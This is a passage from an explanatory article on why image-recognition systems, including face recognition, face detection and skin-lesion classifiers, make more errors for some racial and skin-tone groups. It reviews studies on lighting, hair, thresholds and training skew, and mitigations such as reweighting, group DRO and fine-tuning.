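where α and β set the height of the curve and how fast it falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a majority group has a million training images, a minority has 10,000, and variance falls with the square root of the number of a group's own images (β = 0.5). With invented values for noise and bias, the error rates could be:

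| | Majority, 1,000,000 images | Minority, 10,000 | Minority, 40,000 | Minority, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Bias | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Variance | 1% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Total error | 3% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Gap | | 12 points | 7 points | 3 points |

Collecting 30,000 more minority images would cut the gap from 12 points to 7, and having equal numbers of minority and majority images would cut it to 3. The remaining 3 points come entirely from noise and model bias. Removing them would require clearer photographs and a more flexible network.

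The table holds bias fixed, but bias may change with the racial mix. In the earlier example with one shared weight, training produced a compromise close to the majority's ideal value, and the resulting loss for the minority counts as bias. More images in the same proportions would not reduce this bias, but a larger minority share would. Skewed training data can therefore raise the minority's error through bias as well as variance.

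Chen and colleagues tested their method on text and tables, not images. When they predicted income from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in false negatives between men and women by 40%. Their fitted curves implied that gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 in false positives would remain even with unlimited data. When they predicted hospital deaths from clinical notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while White patients made up 71%.

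Noise and bias are hard to estimate for inputs as complex as images. Researchers who study faces usually vary or control one possible cause at a time and check whether the gap changes.

### Lighting and cameras

Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so a camera setting that suits a pale face can leave a dark one under-exposed. The pixel values then cluster near black, and the shading that shows the shape of the face fades. Over-exposure causes a similar loss of shading near white.

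Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in MORPH, a collection of about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, brightness averaged 139 for African American men and 188 for Caucasian men. The researchers also calculated how far each face's skin pixels lay, on average, from that face's mean brightness. This spread was about 35 in photographs of medium brightness, but only about 24 in the darkest 5% and 26 in the brightest 5%.

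They then compared photographs of different people using ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, and a commercial algorithm. For each, they set the threshold that gave Caucasian men one false match in 10,000 comparisons. These are the false matches per 100,000 comparisons, where "middle" means the middle 70% of photographs by brightness:

| Group | ArcFace, both very dark | ArcFace, both middle | ArcFace, both very bright | Commercial, both middle |
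|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | too few pairs | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Caucasian women | too few pairs | 36 | 101 | 53 |
| African American men | 46 | 37 | too few pairs | 3 |
| African American women | 519 | 327 | too few pairs | 26 |

Bad exposure raised false matches in every group, but it explains little of the racial gap. Even at middle brightness, ArcFace made about four times as many false matches for African American men as for Caucasian men, and nine times as many for African American women as for Caucasian women. Only about 6% of the comparisons between African American men involved two under-exposed photographs. If those pairs had the same false match rate as pairs of middle brightness, the group's overall rate would fall by roughly 1%. However, the middle range is wide, so comparing only photographs within it does not fully equalise the groups' brightness.

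Among men, the commercial algorithm reversed the gap, with about a third as many false matches for African Americans as for Caucasians. Both algorithms compared the same photographs, so poor photography alone cannot explain gaps in opposite directions. The algorithms may have learned from different data, but Wu and colleagues did not know the commercial one's training data.

Photography matters more when a system has to recognise two pictures of the same person. The main evidence is *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019), which evaluated 11 commercial camera systems at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, explains that a single matching algorithm compared the photographs from all 11. Similarity scores for two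 pictures of the same person were higher for people with lighter faces, and lightness predicted the scores better than race did. The strength of the effect varied between camera systems, and since the matching algorithm was always the same, this variation must have come from how the systems took their pictures.

### When software cannot find the face

A system has to find the faces in a picture before it can compare them. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 624 volunteers used two photo kiosks intended for processing travellers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the other failed for 44. Skin lightness, which the researchers measured with a colour meter, predicted the second kiosk's failures better than race did. Glasses, head coverings and greater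 age also made failure more likely.

To check whether the face detector was to blame, the researchers ran three freely available detectors on the first kiosk's pictures. An old detector from the OpenCV library missed 8.4% of the faces, another from the Dlib library missed 4.0%, and a newer neural network missed none. For people without glasses or head coverings, the OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24% for the darkest. The 24% estimate has a standard error of 8 points, but the difference is still large.

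The newer network found every face, so the pictures contained enough information, and the old detectors' failures were not noise in Chen and colleagues' sense. But the old detectors did well on carefully posed photographs of the same volunteers, missing at most 0.32% of them. Either better photography or better software could therefore have removed most of the gap. Training skew may also have contributed, since the study does not establish which faces the old detectors were trained on.

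### Changing skin tone in the photograph

A more direct test of the effect of skin colour is to alter it and leave the rest of the face unchanged. Muthukumar did this in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, using photographs of members of parliament from the six countries that Buolamwini and Gebru had used. The classifier, an open-source network called DEX, correctly identified the gender of 96.7% of light-skinned women but 78.0% of dark-skinned women. It was right for 99.5% of men in both groups.

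The experiment separated each picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels. Light and dark skin had very similar values in the colour channels, so Muthukumar changed only the brightness of the skin. One method added the same amount to every pixel. A slower method, optimal transport, reshaped the distribution of brightness to match another face's, which gave more realistic pictures.

Lightening the photographs of the 177 dark-skinned women corrected the classifier's answer for 8 of them with the simple method and 10 with optimal transport. The classifier had misclassified only about 39 of these women, so lightening corrected 21% to 26% of the errors. If it introduced no new errors, it closed between a quarter and a third of the gap with light-skinned women. Muthukumar's conclusion that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect is therefore too strong. However, darkening the photographs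 of 271 light-skinned women produced only two to six new errors, far too few to recreate the gap.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from features that tend to accompany dark skin in this dataset, such as hairstyle, facial structure or make-up. This is compatible with training skew, because a network trained on few images of African women may have learned too little about their hairstyles as well as their skin. Muthukumar still attributes the gap largely to unbalanced data.

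The altered pictures were not always realistic, and the method could accidentally strengthen or weaken the effects of lighting. The study also left out the 16.5% of dark-skinned women and 8.4% of light-skinned women whose faces the software failed to detect, so it may have missed an effect of skin tone that came before classification.

Gender classification is also a different task from recognising individuals. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by researchers at Notre Dame and Florida Tech, describes a test of whether darker skin leads to false matches. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared two sets of photograph pairs from the MORPH dataset, with each pair showing two different African American men. One set had similarity scores high enough to cause false matches, and the other had scores near the middle of the range. If dark skin caused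 false matches, the high-scoring set should have contained more of the darkest faces. Human raters found almost the same mix of skin tones in both sets, and a second experiment with colour-corrected photographs gave the same result.

Few of these men had light skin, so the test could not detect a difference between very light and very dark faces. But the review also cites a study that found more false matches for African American men than for Caucasian men under 40, and the reverse from age 40. Skin tone alone is unlikely to explain that reversal. There is stronger evidence that dark skin makes it harder for some systems to photograph a face, find it or match it to another picture of the same person.

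### Hair and the visible part of the face

Hair can cover much of a face, and hairstyles differ between groups. The Notre Dame researchers have studied this mostly as an explanation for the gap between men and women. In MORPH, the face fills 45% to 70% of the cropped picture for most men, but only 25% to 45% for most women. The 2023 review describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues masked the outer parts of every picture and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed a similar area of face. Women's false non-match rate was then the same as men's or slightly lower among both African Americans and Caucasians, but women still had more false matches.

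Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues controlled for hair more strictly in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022). They removed bald people and men with facial hair, then kept only pairs of one woman and one man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. They compared similarity scores between different women with those between different men, and measured the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. With ArcFace, this gap fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for African Americans, but only from 0.25 to 0.19 for Caucasians. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women had gaps of similar size before hair was matched, and these also shrank.

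These results concern gender and may not apply to race. The strict selection left only 684 photographs of Caucasian men and 684 of Caucasian women. The researchers consider their same-person results unreliable in several comparisons because so few pairs remained.

The evidence on beards and moustaches is more relevant to race. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) compared African American and Caucasian men in MORPH. The table gives d′ for a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, calculated here from the scores for same-person and different-person pairs. A higher d′ means that the network separates the two kinds of pair better.

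| Photographs compared | African American men | Caucasian men |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 6.20 | 6.86 |
| One clean-shaven, one with facial hair | 6.29 | 6.11 |
| Both with facial hair | 7.10 | 6.82 |

CASIA-WebFace is 85% Caucasian, yet the network separated pairs of photographs better for Caucasian men only when the men in both were clean-shaven. The same network could therefore do better on African Americans if the test set had many bearded men, but would do better on Caucasians if the men were clean-shaven.

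The researchers also trained networks on 5,000 men who each had photographs with and without facial hair, and varied the share with facial hair. When the two kinds of photograph were equal in number, d′ was still higher for Caucasian men on clean-shaven pairs and for African American men on the other two kinds of pair. Larger training sets raised accuracy for every kind of pair but did not remove these differences. This is good evidence that the choice of test photographs can change a racial comparison, though d′ doesn't measure the errors people experience at a shared threshold.

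### One threshold for different scores

Wu and colleagues' test also shows the effect of a shared threshold. At middle brightness, ArcFace separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs almost equally well for Caucasian women (d′ of 8.3) and African American women (d′ of 8.2), yet at the shared threshold African American women had nine times as many false matches. Among men, d′ was higher for African Americans (9.9) than for Caucasians (8.9), but African Americans still had about four times as many false matches.

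With a separate threshold for each group, African American men might well have fewer errors than Caucasian men. However, d′ summarises the whole range of scores, whereas false matches depend on the extreme tail, so nearly equal values of d′ don't guarantee equal accuracy.

The threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in errors, but it doesn't cause the difference in scores. One cause may be that shared features raise the score when two people of the same sex or race are compared, which Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) call "broad homogeneity", and that this effect is stronger in some groups than in others. Skewed training data may be another cause, since Kolla and Savadamuthu found that balanced training brought the thresholds needed for different races closer together. A gap in errors can therefore result from skewed training data and a shared threshold together.

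### Hard images in a Brazilian test

Some racial gaps appear mainly when photographs are low-quality, as Wang and colleagues found when they degraded test pictures. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UFPR-PEs* with naturally low-quality images from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, who had declared their own race or colour in official records. The categories include *parda*, which describes 45% of Brazilians and has no direct English equivalent, and "yellow", the census term for people of East Asian origin.

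An ArcFace network searched for each face among 70,861 official portraits and ranked the right person first for 99.97% of easy images, 98.97% of medium ones and 19.10% of hard ones. Accuracy was near perfect for every racial group on the easy and medium images. On the hard images, it was highest for white people, lower for black and *parda* people, whose results were similar, and lower still for yellow and indigenous people.

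This order does not follow skin tone. It also changed when the network had to decide whether each person was among the portraits at all. Indigenous people then had the highest accuracy and yellow people the lowest. Together these two categories make up only 1% of Brazil's population, so their figures may be based on fewer people and be less certain.

A more serious problem is that the researchers classified an image as hard if a face recognition network gave it a similarity of 0.30 or less to the same person's portrait. This definition almost guarantees poor results on hard images and can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 10% of one group's images and 2% of another's are hard, and the network recognises 19% of the hard images in both. The network would make many more errors on the first group, but a comparison of hard images alone would show no difference. The researchers also tested only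 one network, so their results cannot show whether training skew affected the order of the groups.

### Skew outside the training data

Some of the other causes are skews in the cameras, thresholds and tests. Wu and colleagues found that recognition generally worked best for all four groups when skin brightness was between about 160 and 205. In MORPH, 62% of Caucasian men's photographs fell in that range, but only 24% of African American men's did, so the lighting suited lighter skin better. The researchers recommend adjusting the lighting for each person. With more training photographs, a network could learn to use the detail left in a dark picture, but it could not restore detail that the camera never recorded.

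A threshold can also be unsuitable for some groups because developers chose it using skewed data. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a developer who tested only group A would not discover that false matches were 43 times as common in group B.

Unrepresentative test users can hide a failure just as a skewed benchmark can. The second kiosk at the Maryland facility had an estimated failure rate of 0.45% for people with the lightest skin and 8.0% for those with the darkest, leaving aside glasses and head coverings. Cook and colleagues suggest that earlier testing may have missed the problem partly because most test users had lighter skin.

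The tools researchers use to control for hairstyles can be less accurate for one race. Bhatta and colleagues tested their method of detecting facial hair, which combined software from Microsoft and Amazon, on 100 clean-shaven men of each race. It correctly classified 81 of the Caucasian men but only 32 of the African American men, partly because shadows and variations in skin pigment can look like stubble. A study that selects clean-shaven men with such a tool would discard most of the suitable photographs of African American men, and those it kept might not be typical of the group.

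## Whether changing the loss or the training method closes the gap

A classifier may do worse on a minority group because that group's errors add little to the average loss. If so, giving those errors more weight should narrow the gap. In the pedestrian study, this reweighting raised accuracy for both groups but left the gap almost unchanged. In more thorough experiments, the effect has depended heavily on whether the network can already fit all its training images.

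### Three ways to make a minority count for more

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on its group. The usual weight is one divided by the group's share of the training data, so training minimises

(1/n) × [ℓ₁(w)/p₁ + ℓ₂(w)/p₂ + … + ℓₙ(w)/pₙ],

where pᵢ is the share of the group that image i belongs to. With 95 majority images and five minority images, each minority image counts 19 times as much as each majority image, and the two groups have equal influence.

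Oversampling shows the network minority images more often. With K groups, the program draws each image from group g with probability 1/(K × n_g), where n_g is the number of images in that group. In the same collection, each minority image has a 10% chance of being drawn and each majority image about 0.5%. On average, oversampling moves the weights in the same direction as reweighting. Subsampling is a cruder alternative that discards majority images until the groups are equal in size, which here would leave ten of the 100 images.

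Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains for whichever group is worst off. If L_g is the average loss on group g, it minimises

the largest of L₁(w), L₂(w), …, L_K(w).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed a practical version of distributionally robust optimization for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each update, it multiplies the weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is the step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one update with η = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60.

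The three objectives give different results in the earlier example with one shared weight, where the majority does best at θ = 0 and the minority at θ = 1. Suppose that the minority's photographs are also blurred, which adds 0.3 to its loss at every setting. For a group share of 5%, the results are:

| Training objective | Where the weight settles | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
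|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.039 |
| Reweighting | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.140 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Reweighting helps the minority considerably but more than triples the average loss. Group DRO equalizes the two groups' losses by shifting more weight to the minority, which raises the majority's loss by almost twice as much as it lowers the minority's. It doesn't distinguish loss caused by blurred photographs from loss caused by neglect during training, so it can harm the majority for little benefit.

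### When the network already fits every image

Large networks often reach a loss near zero on every training image, and multiplying that loss by 19 leaves it near zero. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one label up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, close to the 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random initialization.

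The effect fades because, once a network classifies an image well, the loss is roughly e^(−z), where z is the correct label's lead over the other label. Multiplying that loss by 19 is the same as reducing z by the logarithm of 19, about 2.9. That reduction matters when z is around 5 but hardly at all when z is around 100.

Suppose two images with different labels lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and z grows by s for each unit of distance from the boundary between the labels. If one image has 19 times the weight of the other, the boundary settles about 2.9/(2s) from the midpoint, on the side of the image with less weight. That distance is 0.29 when s is 5 and 0.03 when s is 50. Training can always lower the loss further by increasing s, so the boundary moves back toward the midpoint.

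A penalty on large weights stops s from growing, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect also faded on photographs. In its simpler tests, where a straight line could separate the labels, neither the penalty nor dropout made much difference after 10,000 epochs. A developer who relies on a penalty therefore has to tune its strength for the particular network and data.

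### Penalties, early stopping and the size of the network

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA by training a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well by treating a man's face as evidence of dark hair. Such a clue is a spurious correlation, which works for most training images but has nothing to do with the correct answer. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by gender and hair colour and measured accuracy on the group the network classified least accurately.

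With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, but each correctly classified only 41.1% of new images in the worst group. The researchers then made the penalty on the weights a thousand times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Worst-group accuracy was then 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, group DRO helped even with the standard penalty, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

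The researchers also compared the methods after choosing the best settings for each:

| Method | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 47.8% | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Oversampling | 92.9% | 83.3% | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO lowers overall accuracy on CelebA by two points. Blond men are under 1% of the photographs, so improving accuracy for them prevents few errors in total. If they are the worst-off group both with and without group DRO, the method makes about 3.5 fewer errors on them in every 1,000 photographs and about 23 more on everyone else. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a 48% success rate harms the people who get it.

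A network will probably lose some accuracy when it stops using a predictive feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a form of regression, relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on data with the same mix as the training data.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on the hair-colour task with a reweighted loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in the worst group. The largest networks fitted every training image but misclassified more than 60% of that group's new images, even though their overall error was lower.

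Their explanation is that a network that fits every training image has to memorise the ones its general rule gets wrong, and training favours rules that leave fewer to memorise. Suppose that gender predicts hair colour correctly in 950 of 1,000 photographs, while the visible hair does so in only 900 because of hats and shadows. Using gender leaves 50 images to memorise and using hair leaves 100, so the network learns to use gender. Reweighting does not change these counts, but if the data is subsampled to 50 photographs that gender gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, using gender still leaves 50 to memorise while using hair leaves only ten.

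In their experiment, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an overall error of 11.1%. The best small reweighted network had a similar overall error (11.3%) but a much higher worst-group error. Both overall errors are about twice the 5% that ordinary training achieved in the 2019 study with a different network, so discarding most of the data leads to many more errors on the majority.

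How far this applies to racial groups depends on the task. In simulations, increasing network size no longer harmed the worst-performing group when the researchers removed the spurious clue or made the groups equal in size. If a gender classifier's training data has the same share of women among Black and White people, race is not a clue to the label. The memorisation argument is more relevant where race and label are correlated, as with the basketball photographs in ImageNet. In either case, the effect of reweighting can still fade once the network fits every training image.

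### Skin cancer on dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) compared changing the training method with training on new data. The researchers collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. This set, called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 208 photographs of skin types I–II and 207 of types V–VI. The researchers matched these two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date.

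They tested three programs that classify lesions as benign or malignant. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Original test images | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
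| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists, from photographs | | 0.75 | 0.62 |

All three programs did far worse than on their original test images, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. DeepDerm was no better than chance on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Part of that difference comes from the threshold, since DeepDerm also wrongly flagged a smaller share of benign lesions on dark skin (32%, against 62% on light skin).

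The mix of diseases also explains some of the gap. Despite the matching, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the researchers kept only common diseases, the AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81), but remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were trained mostly on images of White patients, while ModelDerm was trained on images of White and Asian patients. This pattern fits training skew, but 16 cancers are too few to measure the gaps precisely. A later meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reports an average AUC gap of 0.07 between skin tones.

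The researchers retrained DeepDerm on its original data using group DRO, CORAL and CDANN, three methods meant to make accuracy more even across groups. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the average and spread of their embeddings. CDANN trains a second network to predict an image's group from its embedding, and trains the classifier to produce embeddings that make this prediction fail. None of the methods narrowed the gap. With group DRO, for example, the AUC was 0.63 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin.

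Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the real limitation was the lack of diverse training data. But their test of the methods was not entirely fair. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), explains that the training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers grouped them by source and diagnosis instead. If images of dark-skinned patients were scattered among those groups, group DRO could not prioritize them.

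Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on new images, worked much better and closed the gap without reducing performance on light skin. The researchers used 60% of DDI, about 390 photographs, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77.

Some of this improvement probably came from learning what photographs from these clinics look like. The HAM 10000 network, for instance, had been trained only on magnified images taken with a dermatoscope. That would explain why performance also improved on light skin, but not easily why it improved much more on dark skin. The results also cover only DDI photographs, and fine-tuning on a few hundred images can make a network worse at the kind of image it was first trained on.

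Reweighting also cannot correct poor labels. The dermatologists' majority vote caught 84% of the cancers on light skin but only 40% of those on dark skin. If such votes supply the training labels, giving images of dark skin more weight also gives their labeling errors more weight. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a later review, concludes more broadly that demographic balance alone does not remove bias, because image type, disease mix and the method of diagnosis also matter.

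### Weights that follow skin tone

Skin-type categories can hide scarce tones within a common category. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, therefore gave each image its own weight. They calculated the tone of each skin pixel from its lightness and yellowness,

tone angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*),

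and measured how far each image's range of angles lay from that of a typical training image. If f is the density of training images at that distance, the weight is

w = 1 − (f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f).

If the density runs from 0.1 to 4.0, an image at a density of 1.0 has a weight of 0.77. The rarest images have a weight of 1 and the most typical have a weight of 0, so typical images contribute almost nothing to the loss. This weighting is extreme and could easily harm the majority.

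The researchers compared this method with ordinary reweighting by category in three networks. They judged fairness by the correlation between the number of training images at a given distance and the accuracy at that distance, using 11 ways of measuring distance. The new method weakened the correlation on seven of the 11 measures in ResNet-50 but strengthened it on eight in MobileNetV2. Paxton and colleagues consider their method superior overall, but with so many combinations of networks and distance measures, some improvement is likely by chance.

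Their results for the darkest skin are even weaker evidence, because the results table has only four images of type VI. Reweighting by category raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 25% to 75%, which means two more correct answers, and lowered MobileNetV2's from 50% to 25%. Scarcity was not the only influence on accuracy, since all three networks were less accurate on the lightest type, which made up 80% of the images, than on types II to V.

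### A separate model for each skin-tone group

When two groups need different values for the same weights, a developer can avoid the conflict by training a separate network for each. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, using images of lesions from DDI and a second collection. They trained each network on 165 images, taken either from one skin-tone group or equally from all three.

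| Skin types tested | AUC, balanced network | AUC, network for that group |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| III–IV | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| V–VI | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell from 0.10 to 0.06, but the improvement was on lighter skin, where accuracy had been lowest. Accuracy on darker skin did not improve, even though the network for darker skin was trained on about three times as many dark-skinned examples as the balanced network. The original gap was also the reverse of the usual pattern, perhaps because the chosen lesions were easier to classify on dark skin.

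No group did worse here, but the equal training sets probably mask a drawback of using separate networks. After filtering, the two collections had 1,173 images of types I–II and only 216 of types V–VI. A developer who used all the images would have a much smaller training set for dark skin, and the network trained on it could not learn from the lesions of lighter-skinned patients. The system also needs each patient's skin type to choose a network.

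### Pushing apart the most similar strangers

In face recognition, a method can target false matches more directly. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, start from the usual ArcFace loss, which pulls each photograph's embedding towards a learned centre for that person. A working system compares photographs with each other, not with centres, and false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. Their method, DeSCon, adds a loss for exactly those pairs. For a photograph a, another photograph b of the same person, and a set N of photographs of other people, the added loss is

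−log [ e^(s × cos(a, b)) / (e^(s × cos(a, b)) + sum over x in N of e^(s × cos(a, x))) ],

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings and s is 64. A stranger with a similarity of 0.5 is pushed away about 360,000 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.3. In the version that worked best, N contains the ten most similar strangers from the same racial group. Skewed training sets also get group weights, so that with four groups, one that supplies 10% of the images has a weight of 2.5.

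The table compares ArcFace alone with this version of DeSCon. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the groups' false match rates at a shared threshold, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

| Training set | Test set | Same-person pairs accepted | Inequality of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface | RFW | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.637 → 0.577 |
| BUPT-Balancedface | BFW | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.440 → 0.418 |
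| BUPT-Globalface | RFW | 78.5% → 78.9% | 0.637 → 0.455 |
| BUPT-Globalface | BFW | 74.9% → 74.9% | 0.820 → 0.662 |

DeSCon lowered inequality in every row without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. However, the RFW figures are very fragile. The coefficients take only a few values, about 0.06 apart, as they would if 11 false matches were divided among four groups. Moving one false match from the worst-off group to the best-off group could account for the whole fall from 0.637 to 0.455. The BFW results do not show such coarse steps, and a larger network improved more on that test set, from 0.641 to 0.344.

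Inequality remained substantial even with DeSCon and training on equal numbers of each race. Other methods improve fairness but reduce accuracy for everyone. MixFairFace, which Linghu and colleagues retrained for comparison, made false non-matches more even across races on RFW, but on IJB-C it accepted 73.4% of same-person pairs, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace.

### Data or algorithm

Researchers argued publicly over these questions in June 2020. PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one that would match the original if blurred again. Many sharp faces can match the same blurry picture, and when a user entered a blurry picture of Barack Obama, PULSE produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". According to Synced (2020), he blamed the mostly white training photographs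 and predicted that the same system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing and that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". According to an account in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, LeCun answered that he had not called data the only cause, and he listed features, network design, the loss and deployment as others. But he maintained that data was the main cause in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features. He preferred to address the bias by showing the network each category equally often. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that balancing the categories this way is also a choice about the algorithm.

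The dermatology study gives LeCun's position some support, since new images helped and new training methods did not. But his remedy is oversampling, and Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that its effect can fade in the large networks he was describing. After PULSE's developers retrained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

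Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that design choices made for unrelated reasons also shift errors onto rare groups. One such choice is compression, which shrinks a network so it can run on a phone, often by deleting weights that seem unimportant. In the earlier example, deleting a weight that only a 5% minority needs raises the average loss by 0.025, while deleting one that everybody needs raises it by 0.5. A program that first deletes the weights whose removal raises the average loss least will therefore delete the minority's weight before the shared one.

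Private training can also reduce the influence of misclassified minority images. To keep training images from being recovered from the network, it caps the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise. If the cap is 1, a well-classified majority image with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, but a misclassified minority image with a gradient of length 5 loses 80% of its influence. This counteracts reweighting, which is meant to give such images more influence.

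Hooker also doubts that developers can often fix the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would have to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Reweighting by group and group DRO need the same labels, so these algorithmic remedies do not avoid the problem.
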